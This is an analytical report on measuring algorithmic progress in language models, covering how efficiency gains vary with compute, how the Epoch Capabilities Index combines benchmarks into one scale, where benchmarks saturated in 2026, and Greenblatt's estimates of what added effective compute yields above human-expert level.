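In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call an improvement *compute-independent* if it helps by a similar amount at low and high compute. They call it *compute-dependent* if it helps little or even does harm at low compute but helps a great deal at high compute. From published results, they estimate compute-dependent gains of 20× to 50× for the transformer, 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts designs and about 5× to 7× for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier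 ones. Their compute-independent examples, such as layer normalisation (a step that keeps a network's internal numbers in a manageable range), give gains of about 1.7×.

They then tested several improvements on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each model trained for 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps the unmodified model needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model needed.

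| Improvement | Classification | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The three independent ones together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

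Multi-query attention saves memory by having parallel parts of the attention step share working data, and rotary encoding gives the network each token's position in the text. FlashAttention rearranges the same arithmetic to suit the chips, so it doesn't reduce FLOP, but it cut training time by 22% in the smaller model and 34% in the larger.

The experiments support the classification less strongly than Sanderson and colleagues believe. Both compute-dependent improvements went from harmful to roughly neutral, but neither showed a gain. The three compute-independent improvements lost part of their advantage when the model only doubled in size. Their combined gain fell from 3.48× to 1.80×, which is hard to describe as similar at both scales, as the paper's definition requires. The runs also stopped at about a twelfth of the 600,000 steps that the full-size model needs to converge. The exact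 values deserve little weight, because the paper reports that both attention changes ended with a lower loss than the unmodified larger model, which should give a gain of at least 1× under its scoring rule.

Josephson (2025), a co-author of the paper, concedes in a plainer account, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, that the two classes are ends of a continuum. He still estimates that compute-dependent changes have produced perhaps 99% of the total gain. This agrees with Gundlach and colleagues, but the two estimates are not independent, because the transformer dominates both.

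Sanderson and colleagues' main real-world case is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developers could not freely buy the most advanced American chips. Its training took 2.788 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million, about 11 times as many, on faster chips and performed no better. Sanderson and colleagues list the different chips and several recipe changes made at once among the confounding factors. The doubts about the efficiency of Meta's recipe also apply here. The case can't show whether the saving grows or shrinks with scale, because it compares the two recipes at only one capability level.

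Estimates of the mixture-of-experts gain differ. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant 2×. Forethought cites two later papers in which the gain grows with compute, one estimating 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20. The two estimates conflict, since a gain that grows with compute should be smaller for the smaller run. But if either is right, scale-dependent changes account for even more of past progress than Gundlach and colleagues calculated.

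### Gains that shrink

Optimisers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of text, give the clearest example of shrinking gains. Many papers have claimed that a new optimiser is up to twice as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten rivals with AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning AdamW as thoroughly as the others. On the smallest models, AdamW needed 1.4 times as many tokens as the best rivals, which included one called Muon. On the largest, it needed only 1.1 times as many. A laboratory that applied the small-model figure to a big model would have greatly overestimated the gain. The paper also found that adjusting the learning rate alone made a common AdamW baseline up to twice as fast, so poor tuning of AdamW can create an apparent gain as large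 as those claimed for new optimisers.

Their largest model is tiny by commercial standards, and the trend may not continue. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon's advantage over AdamW increases with batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment. Very large training runs tend to use large batches to keep many chips busy. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens reached a lower loss with Muon than with AdamW, although Muon used batches twice as large. The gain from an optimiser thus depends on at least two quantities that grow with scale, and they may have opposite effects on it.

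The answer also depends on how performance is measured. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared models after fine-tuning. Muon was ahead when the models had been pre-trained on little text, but AdamW overtook it once they had been pre-trained on enough. The larger the model, the fewer tokens per parameter AdamW needed to overtake Muon. Two recipes can therefore rank differently by loss than by the performance users care about, with the difference appearing only at scale.

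Data filtering may behave the same way. Forethought cites a paper which claims that removing low-quality text helps small training runs more than larger ones and, with enough compute, is worse than not filtering. If that holds widely, it affects the estimates more than any optimiser does, because Ho attributes much of recent progress to better data.

### Do gains found at small scale survive at large scale?

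Developers cannot test every idea in a full-sized run, so they have to guess which small-scale gains will hold at full scale. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Josephson raises the concern that the most valuable improvements look unpromising in small tests, so only organisations with a lot of compute will find them.

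Tom Davidson of Forethought disputes this. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer of the world's training runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that the meaning of "small" has changed. An experiment on a few hundred modern chips is small next to the training of GPT-4 but enormous by the standards of a few years ago, and it may be large enough to reveal a gain that depends on scale. Both may be right, because a test can be much smaller than the final run, which is all Davidson's argument requires, and still be large in absolute terms, as Josephson's requires.

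Some forecasters have argued in online discussions that only progress at frontier scale counts. They point to the many published ideas that worked on small tasks but failed or did harm when combined with everything else in a large run. One participant guesses that developers confirm that an idea works within about two orders of magnitude of the final run's compute before they rely on it. On this view, an efficiency gain at 10^20 FLOP and one at 10^26 FLOP are different things in practice, even if the same formula describes both.

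The opposing forecasters reply that "frontier scale" only means the largest run of the moment. If gains found below it were worthless, nothing learned so far would help anyone train a powerful system with ten or a hundred times more compute than today's. Yet developers still use transformers and mixture-of-experts designs. The original transformer was trained with roughly 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP, and newer ones are trained with more than 10^26, so that improvement has held up across about seven orders of magnitude. Proponents of the frontier view accept that old gains accumulate. They claim only that each new gain takes a larger experiment to find, much as in economists' models of research where the easiest discoveries come first.

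The improvements still in use refute the strong version of the frontier view. They are much weaker evidence about a new idea's chances, because they don't include the methods that developers tried and dropped.

### Which way the error runs

A gain measured at an older capability level is smaller than the gain at the frontier if the new recipe has the steeper scaling curve, and larger if the old recipe does. For major architecture changes, the evidence points towards underestimates. Someone who measured a 6× gain from LSTMs to transformers at 10^15 FLOP and assumed it still held at 10^23 would have underestimated the gain by a factor of hundreds, or by more than a thousand if the fitted curves hold over that whole range.

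For small refinements, estimates more often overstate the gain. Muon's advantage fell from 1.4× to 1.1× and layer normalisation's from 1.84× to 1.42×, while a set of refinements to the transformer delivered less than half the gain predicted by multiplying their individual gains. Ideas that nobody has tried in a large run are the most likely to disappoint, because developers have already discarded the older ideas that failed.

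Catch-up rates like Scher's contain errors in both directions. They compare whole recipes, including any architecture that improves faster with compute, mostly at less compute than the leading models use, which would make the rates too low for the frontier. Savings from distillation have the opposite effect. Nobody has measured how far these errors offset each other for language models since 2023.

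## Can a capability index spanning many model generations measure gains at the frontier?

Tracking efficiency gains up to the frontier requires a score that is comparable across several generations of models. A single test rarely provides one. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score too close to full marks for the test to separate them. On a new and very hard test, almost every model scores near zero. As a result, a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 have usually taken different tests.

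A better test of the same size can't fix this, as *A benchmark is a sensor* explains using a test of 1,000 questions. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test measures abilities near that difficulty precisely and others poorly. If the difficulty varies widely, the test covers a broad range, but the results are noisy because there are few questions at each level.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the problem by combining many benchmarks into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) describes the method. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, which it says drew on 41 benchmarks by June 2026.

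### Putting every test on one scale

The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α:

**expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))**

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises with capability around that point.

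An index can link an easy test to a hard one through models evaluated on both. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, scored 78% on a mock version of AIME, a school mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. If both tests had a slope of 1, the formula would put GPT-5 mini 1.3 units above the difficulty of the mock AIME and 1.5 units below that of FrontierMath, so FrontierMath would be 2.7 units harder. A stronger model that scored 50% on FrontierMath should then score about 94% on the mock AIME, even if it was never evaluated on that test.

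Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that best reproduced the recorded scores. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs, and left out models with three scores or fewer. They did not use release dates or training compute in the fit. This matters for measuring efficiency because an index that assumes a link between compute and capability can't be used to discover one.

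The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of working out which noun an ambiguous pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65. The published index uses more convenient numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI notes that the index has no maximum.

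Two benchmarks in the published index have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The first two rows below are Epoch AI's figures. The last two apply the same formula to the scores of the two highest-ranked models in early November 2026.

| Capability on the index | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
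|---|---|---|
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

A five-point gain on the index raises the expected ARC-AGI score by 24 percentage points when it starts from 145, but by only half a point, too little to detect, when it starts from 169. WeirdML still separates the two leading models by about four points. As models improve, the index therefore depends on fewer of its benchmarks to tell the best ones apart.

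The formula generally fits well, accounting for about 81% of the variation on average in benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores. When Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time, the estimated yearly rise in the best models' capability stayed close to its original value.

### From index scores to a yearly efficiency gain

The efficiency estimate uses the straight-line formula from the first section, in which k is the capability gained from extra compute and b stands for the quality of the recipe:

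**C = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Ho and colleagues went from this formula to a yearly rate in four steps:

1. They took three families of Meta models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, treating each family as one recipe at several sizes. They plotted capability against the logarithm of compute within each family and averaged the three slopes, which gave k = 0.168.
2. For every other model with a compute estimate, they subtracted k × ln(training compute) from its capability. What remained was that model's b.
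3. They took the models that had been at the capability frontier when they came out, leaving out distilled ones, and measured how fast b rose with release date. It rose by 0.297 a year.
4. They divided the yearly rise by the slope and took the exponential: e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = e^1.77, or about 5.9. The compute needed for a given capability fell about 6× a year.

With a k of 0.168, ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Training compute growing about 4.5× a year therefore adds about 0.25 units a year. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, so better recipes account for a little over half of that rise.

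The estimate is very sensitive to k, which determines both how much of a score increase is attributed to compute and how much compute the rest is equivalent to. Suppose one model scores 1.60 after 10^24 FLOP and another, released a year later, scores 2.30 after 10^25 FLOP. If k is 0.168, the extra compute accounts for 0.39 of the 0.70 units and better recipes account for the other 0.31, so the efficiency gain is about 6×. If k is 0.12, compute accounts for only 0.28 units and recipes for 0.42, so the gain is 34×. If k is 0.20, the gain is 3×.

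The three Llama families have almost exactly these slopes:

| Family that sets k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

The full range of 1× to 50× a year comes from these intervals. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no fault that would justify leaving it out. Distillation could explain the result, since it would make the small models score unusually well for their compute and the line through the family too flat. As far as Ho and colleagues know, Meta did not use distillation.

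They also tried other ways of making the estimate:

| Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range or interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, models with the highest capability | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Models with the highest b, meaning the best recipes | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| Main estimate with distilled models included | 5× | 2× to 40× |
| k taken from all models with known compute | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
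| One regression on compute and date together | 20× | 7× to 40× |

The 9× figure tracks the models with the most efficient recipes at each date, whether or not they were the most capable. Developers with excellent recipes and modest budgets raise that rate without advancing the capability frontier, so the 6× figure is more relevant to frontier progress. The 2.7× figure is probably too low, because fitting a line through all the models attributes some of the gains from better recipes to compute, which makes k too large (0.22 here).

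It is also hard to separate the effects of compute and recipes by regressing on both compute and date, as explained in the section on scaling laws. The family method handles this better because the recipe stays the same within a family, but the whole estimate depends on about a dozen models from one company.

### The run that is still missing

The index covers a longer period than any single benchmark could. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have scores on it, and the gap between those scores partly reflects more than two years of changes to training recipes. Researchers can also use the index to estimate efficiency for models that no other model matches in capability, which the direct method cannot do.

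That estimate still depends on a training run that nobody has done. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4. With a k of 0.168, OpenAI would have needed e^(1.05 ÷ 0.168), or about 520, times GPT-4's compute to close that gap by scaling up GPT-4's recipe alone. The slope from LLaMA 2 gives about 190 times, and the slope from LLaMA 3.1 gives about 6,300 times. All three figures assume that GPT-4's recipe would have followed a straight line over that whole distance, with a slope taken from another company's models.

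The slope, k, may have changed. Ho and colleagues assume that every improvement raises b and leaves k alone, which is the parallel-curves assumption examined in the previous section. They acknowledge that the gain might be larger at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they had too little data to test this. The Llama models used to estimate k do not reason at length before answering, whereas every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 does. Reasoning training may well change how much a model gains from extra compute, and the estimate can only count that change as a rise in b.

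One of the paper's checks comes closer to observing frontier progress. Ho and colleagues grouped models that used nearly the same amount of compute, within a factor of about 1.4 of a chosen value, and measured how fast the best capability in each group rose over time. Across 19 overlapping groups, the median rise was about 0.4 units a year, with a range from 0.1 to 1.6. The comparison doesn't require scaling up old recipes, because the older and newer models in each group used about the same compute. It shows directly that better recipes raised capability at a fixed amount of compute, including at some of the largest amounts anyone had used.

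The missing run becomes a problem again when someone converts that rise into a compute saving. With a k of 0.168, a rise of 0.4 units corresponds to a saving of about 11×. The data are also thinnest at the highest compute levels, where they matter most. The two groups with the most compute, around 4 × 10^26 FLOP, contain three models each and show a rise of 1.2 units a year. The same conversion gives a saving of more than 1,000× a year, which is hard to believe and suggests that a few unusual models, or poor compute estimates, drive the result.

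More benchmark results would not solve this, because every version of the calculation also needs each model's compute, and there are no reliable public compute figures for closed models. The index can rank a closed frontier model within days of its release, but it may be impossible to estimate that model's b for years.

### The hardest tests and the top of the scale

The capability of the best models is also harder to estimate than that of older models. Ho and colleagues found that the hardest benchmarks in their data were well beyond any model of the time, but they thought the method probably overstated the gap. Few models had done well on these tests, so almost all the scores lay on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where difficulty is hard to estimate.

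On a 50-problem benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that solves one problem scores 2%, which puts it 3.9 units below the benchmark's difficulty. If it solves one more, it scores 4% and the distance falls to 3.2 units. A single lucky answer therefore moves the estimate by 0.7 units, more than the best models usually gain in a year. If the slope were 2, both distances would be half as large, and scores this low provide little evidence about which slope is right.

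Near the top of the curve, the reverse happens, and one careless mistake on a nearly saturated test can greatly lower a model's estimated capability. The current version of the index reduces both effects by including a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%. As a result, a model that scored above 90% on nearly all the available tests would get no index score until Epoch AI found harder ones.

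### Do equal steps on the index mean equal gains?

Critics of AI scales argue that no measure of AI capability has equal units, in the way that a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any point on a thermometer. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a math exam is probably better at math than someone who scores 4, but it doesn't follow that they are one and a half times as good, or that the step from 4 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 8. The index converts scores like these into evenly spaced units by assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, apart from its position and slope. On the critics' view, the even spacing is a product of that assumption. The psychologist Joel Michell has long made a similar complaint about intelligence testing.

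Epoch AI says in its FAQ that, in principle, a 10-point jump should be as "impressive" from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150, though other things people care about need not rise linearly with the index. We can't tell from the scores whether this is right. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the two versions fitted almost equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation.

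The objection weakens some efficiency estimates but not others, depending on how they use the index. Two models with the same score are equally capable on any scale that keeps the models in the same order, however unevenly it spaces them, so the ratio of their compute is a valid efficiency gain even if the critics are right. The objection matters when an analyst measures k at one part of the scale and uses it at another, as the main estimate does when it applies the Llama slopes to frontier models.

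The possible error is large. Suppose that near the frontier, the same real improvement counts for one and a half times as many units as it did among the Llama models. The right k at the frontier would then be 0.252. Keeping the yearly rise of 0.55 units and the 4.5× growth in compute, the estimates become:

| Units awarded for the same improvement near the frontier | k near the frontier | Yearly rise due to compute | Yearly rise due to recipes | Yearly efficiency gain |
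|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as among the Llama models | 0.168 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 6× |
| 1.5 times as many | 0.252 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 2× |
| Two-thirds as many | 0.112 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 30× |

Ho and colleagues found that the best models' rate of improvement roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Critics point out that many new benchmarks appeared at about that time, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and that they separate models more sharply than the older tests. Developers were also training their new reasoning models in these skills, so the apparent acceleration could come partly from a change in what the index measures.

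Several checks suggest that the index's upward trend does not come from a few flattering tests. Choosing a different benchmark to fix the scale made little difference to the results, and dropping random benchmarks kept the yearly rise between 0.43 and 0.64 units. Capability was only 0.12 units higher on tests that developers report publicly than on tests they seem to ignore, a difference small enough to be chance. These checks do not show that the index's units are equal, because every version of the fit used the same kind of curve.

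A better reply would link the index to something outside its tests. One candidate is the time horizon devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures the length of tasks, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Ho and colleagues found that index scores explain about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizon. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* used the index and METR's horizon as two of four measures to check for an acceleration in 2024, and most of the four showed it. But the fit requires taking the logarithm of the horizon, and METR's tasks also became more discriminating at about the same level of difficulty. The two measures may share a distortion, so their agreement is weaker support for the index than it looks.

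An efficiency gain in overall capability is an average over skills that may be improving at quite different rates. In September 2026, Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead with 167. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilds the index with four skills and human results, partly because a single scale of difficulty cannot represent tasks that are trivial for people and hard for AI. For a forecast about automated AI research, the gains in coding and in designing experiments would be more useful than the average.

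### How well the trend has forecast

Ho and colleagues tested the index by projecting its trend from the start of September 2024, using only the models available then. The projection slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They deliberately chose the hardest date to forecast from, just before reasoning models arrived, so the small miss is a good result for the trend as a whole. It is less reassuring for the efficiency estimate, because one change of method was enough to change the trend and there was no sign of it in the earlier data.

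Extending the trend from late 2025 gives a score of about 4.4 for October 2028. The gain over GPT-5 would be about three times GPT-5's gain over GPT-4.5. When Ho and colleagues included the sparse data from before 2023, the yearly rise fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units and the forecast fell to around 3.8. They also converted the forecast into a METR time horizon of about 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be weeks of 168 hours, because the paper's conversion formula gives about 1,900 hours at a score of 4.4. Those 1,900 hours are nearly a year of ordinary working time.

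The models released since then have kept up with the forecast. Based on the two models that fix the published scale, 0.55 units a year is roughly 15 points a year. From GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, the trend reaches about 169 in November 2026 and a little under 200 in October 2028. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They note that Fable 5.2 is above the trend for reasoning models before Astra, but caution that it is a single data point.

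Caution about the index is sensible because it can raise false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress, and their method usually detected it within two or three months. In simulations with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time.

Scores also change after they are published. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in September and 169 in November. Epoch AI refits all the models together whenever new results arrive, and in the autumn it also adopted a new statistical method, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The new method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. But a three-point revision equals two to three months of progress at the usual rate, a large change for anyone estimating a yearly gain from models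 released a few months apart.

The new method lets Epoch AI state its confidence in a ranking. Bogaart and colleagues give a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only 72% that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The top models are also hard to separate on Artificial Analysis's index. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in late November, the blogger thezvi reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 led that index only at the model's most expensive setting. One setting lower, the top models all scored 62.

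### Where the tests ran out in 2026

Several of the tests used in the index became too easy to distinguish the best models during 2026. One is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that Ho and colleagues had listed among the hardest benchmarks. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. ARC-AGI's original puzzles are in the same position, since the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

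Some tests stop measuring progress well before models score 100%. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks. At least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed". A better model may score no higher on such a test, and the index would then show no progress.

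In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it estimated Claude Mythos Preview's at "at least" 16 hours. METR's time horizons had been the main outside check on the index, but because of this limit the two can no longer be compared for the newest models.

Some forecasters now do the reverse and use the index to extrapolate the horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, Claude Fable 5.2, which is 24 points above GPT-5, would have a horizon about 28 times as long. METR's January 2026 figure for GPT-5 was 214 minutes, so the estimate for Fable 5.2 is close to 100 hours, which no existing METR test could confirm or refute.

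In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such extrapolations are far too high for real work. He compares them with data OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI, and finds that the length of research task completed with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated curves. One would expect shorter task lengths on real work, because it is messier than benchmark tasks, which need an answer that a program can check. The slower growth is more serious because, if it holds up, rising index scores and any efficiency gains calculated from them overstate the improvement in AI research ability.

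## What would more effective compute yield above the level of the best human experts?

Forecasters who expect AI systems to take over AI research usually measure the resulting progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. This number is not very informative until they translate it into what the systems could do. Up to the level of the best human experts, they can base the translation on existing models, whose exam scores can be compared with people's. Above that level there are no models to test and no people to compare them with, so forecasters have to extrapolate the measure of skill as well as the trend in compute.

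The most detailed attempt to answer this question is *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), an essay by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He warns that it is more speculative than his usual writing and would have benefited from more work.

### One order of magnitude, split three ways

Better software can give a developer more copies of an AI system on the same chips, faster copies, or more skilled ones. Greenblatt guesses at a mix that developers could achieve. Each OOM of effective compute would bring three times as many copies, each working 1.25 times as fast, plus a gain in skill. He measures skill in two alternative ways:

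- **Rank.** The system's rank among human professionals improves 20-fold, for example from 1,000th best software engineer to 50th best. For a system that is already the best, a further tenfold improvement is like picking the best engineer from ten Earths.
- **Standard deviations (SDs).** The system gains about 1.2 SDs. An SD measures how widely people's abilities are spread. If abilities follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, someone one SD above the average is better than 84% of people, and someone two SDs above is better than 98%.

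His example adds 6 OOMs, which is his median guess for the first year after AI systems fully automate AI research. The company starts with 20,000 copies working at 50 times human speed. He gets this speed by multiplying the gains from working around the clock (3×), thinking faster (5×), coordinating better (2×) and switching between cheap and expensive models (2×), then rounding 60 down to 50. Each copy is as good as the 10th best human AI researcher and perhaps the 100th best person in similar professions.

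| | Start | Change from 6 OOMs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | × 3^6, or 729 | 14.6 million |
| Speed compared with a human | 50× | × 1.25^6, or 3.8 | 191× |
| Equivalent human workers | 1 million | × 2,780 | 2.8 billion |
| Rank in AI research | 10th | × 20^6, or 64 million | Best of 6.4 million Earths |
| Rank in similar professions | 100th | × 64 million | Best of 640,000 Earths |
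| SDs, AI research | 0.5 below the best human | + 7.2 | 6.7 above |
| SDs, similar professions | 1 below the best human | + 7.2 | 6.2 above |

Greenblatt rounds the first three results up to 20 million copies, 200 times human speed and 4 billion workers. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that such a workforce could, within a year, make technological progress as transformative as being able to build almost anything atom by atom. He is very uncertain and says his view could shift greatly.

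### Why the two versions separate

The choice between rank and SDs matters little for systems below the best humans. Take a profession of 2 million people and a system that starts at the median. (Greenblatt claims a constant rank factor only from about the top quarter upwards, so the first step is a simplification.)

| OOMs gained | Rank version | SD version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000th | 1,000,000th |
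| 1 | 50,000th | 230,000th |
| 2 | 2,500th | 16,000th |
| 3 | 125th | 320th |
| 4 | 6th | 1st or 2nd |
| 5 | Best of 3 Earths | Best of 500 Earths |
| 6 | Best of 64 Earths | Best of 1.7 million Earths |
| 8 | Best of 26,000 Earths | Best of 10^15 Earths |

Over the first four OOMs, the two versions never differ by more than a factor of seven. By the eighth, they differ by a factor of tens of billions. The reason is that they assume different tails, the tail being the far end of the distribution where hardly anyone is found. In Greenblatt's formulas, with constants a and b:

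**rank version: share of people better than the AI = 10^(−a × OOMs)**

**SD version: share of people better than the AI ≈ 10^(−(b × OOMs)²)**

In the rank version, every OOM divides the share of people ahead of the AI by 20. In the SD version, the divisor grows with each OOM, from about 4 for the first to 200 for the fourth and 3,300 for the sixth.

The gap is enormous in his 6-OOM example because the system starts near the top. The best person in a profession of 2 million is about 5 SDs above the median, so a system 6 SDs better is about 11 SDs above it. If ability is normally distributed, finding a person that good would take more than 10^21 Earths. Under the rank version, the same gain in effective compute corresponds to fewer than a million Earths.

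Human test scores can't show which tail is right, because nobody scores that high. Greenblatt prefers SDs overall but expects the rank version to be more accurate around the level of top humans, since AI systems have historically taken longer to cross that range than the SD version predicts. Above that range, he thinks the rank version predicts progress that is too slow. For example, he estimates that a Go program trained today with 10^25 FLOP would have 3 to 8 OOMs more effective compute than the first program to beat the best human, and he is confident that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

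The Go argument is weaker than it looks because its result depends on where in that range the true figure lies. At 3 OOMs, the rank version gives the best player from only 8,000 Earths, which would be far too low. At 8 OOMs, it gives the best player from 26 billion Earths, which is high enough to agree with him.

Greenblatt doesn't take the many Earths literally either. Human ability probably peaks around 7 to 9 SDs above the median because brains have physical limits, so a system at 11 SDs would have no human counterpart on any number of Earths. At that level, an SD is a unit of whatever underlying quantity makes some people more skilled than others, and using it assumes that this quantity keeps rising smoothly. Capability indices also lack an equal-interval scale, but the problem is more serious here because no test results exist to check whether the units are evenly spaced.

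### The evidence for 1.2 standard deviations

Greenblatt's figure draws on four comparisons. He describes it as "a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars".

| Comparison | His estimate, in SDs per OOM | Where the data lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | About 1 | Inside the human range |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 on programming and mathematics contests | About 1 | Inside the human range |
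| Brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 | Inside the human range, then extended to brains no human has |
| One training run of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program | 2 to 4 | Mostly inside, ending slightly above the best human |

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives percentiles for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a range of exams. Greenblatt converted these into SDs, using the version of GPT-4 that cannot see images because GPT-3.5 couldn't either. The same conversion works for two exams in the report that he did not list, the bar exam for lawyers and the writing part of the GRE, a graduate school admissions test.

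| Exam | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile | Difference in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam (not on his list) | 10th | 90th | 2.6 |
| Advanced Placement calculus | 0–7th | 43rd–59th | 1.9 |
| GRE verbal | 63rd | 96th | 1.4 |
| LSAT (law school entry) | 40th | 83rd | 1.2 |
| GRE quantitative | 25th | 62nd | 1.0 |
| SAT mathematics (college entry) | 70th | 89th | 0.7 |
| SAT reading and writing | 87th | 93rd | 0.3 |
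| GRE writing (not on his list) | 54th | 54th | 0 |

The average is about 1.1 SDs with or without the two extra exams, so his choice of exams didn't bias the result. But the gain from a single jump between models ranged from 0 to 2.6 SDs, depending on the exam, so the average is a poor guide to a particular profession such as AI research.

The difference in compute is less certain. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training compute in its report, so Greenblatt relies on an outside estimate that GPT-3.5 used about a tenth as much. He widens the gap to 10 to 30 times because OpenAI seems to have made GPT-3.5 too small for its training compute. A gain of 1.1 SDs over 1 to 1.5 OOMs is 0.7 to 1.1 SDs per OOM, which is below his final figure.

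In OpenAI's simulated contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, the reasoning model o1-preview reached the 62nd percentile, o1 the 89th and an early version of o3 the 99.8th (*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, 2025). Greenblatt reads each step as about 1 SD, but the percentiles convert to 0.9 SDs for the first step and 1.7 for the second. The steps are much more uneven by rank, since the share of competitors ahead of the model shrank 3.5-fold and then 55-fold. This supports his view that SDs describe these models better than ranks do.

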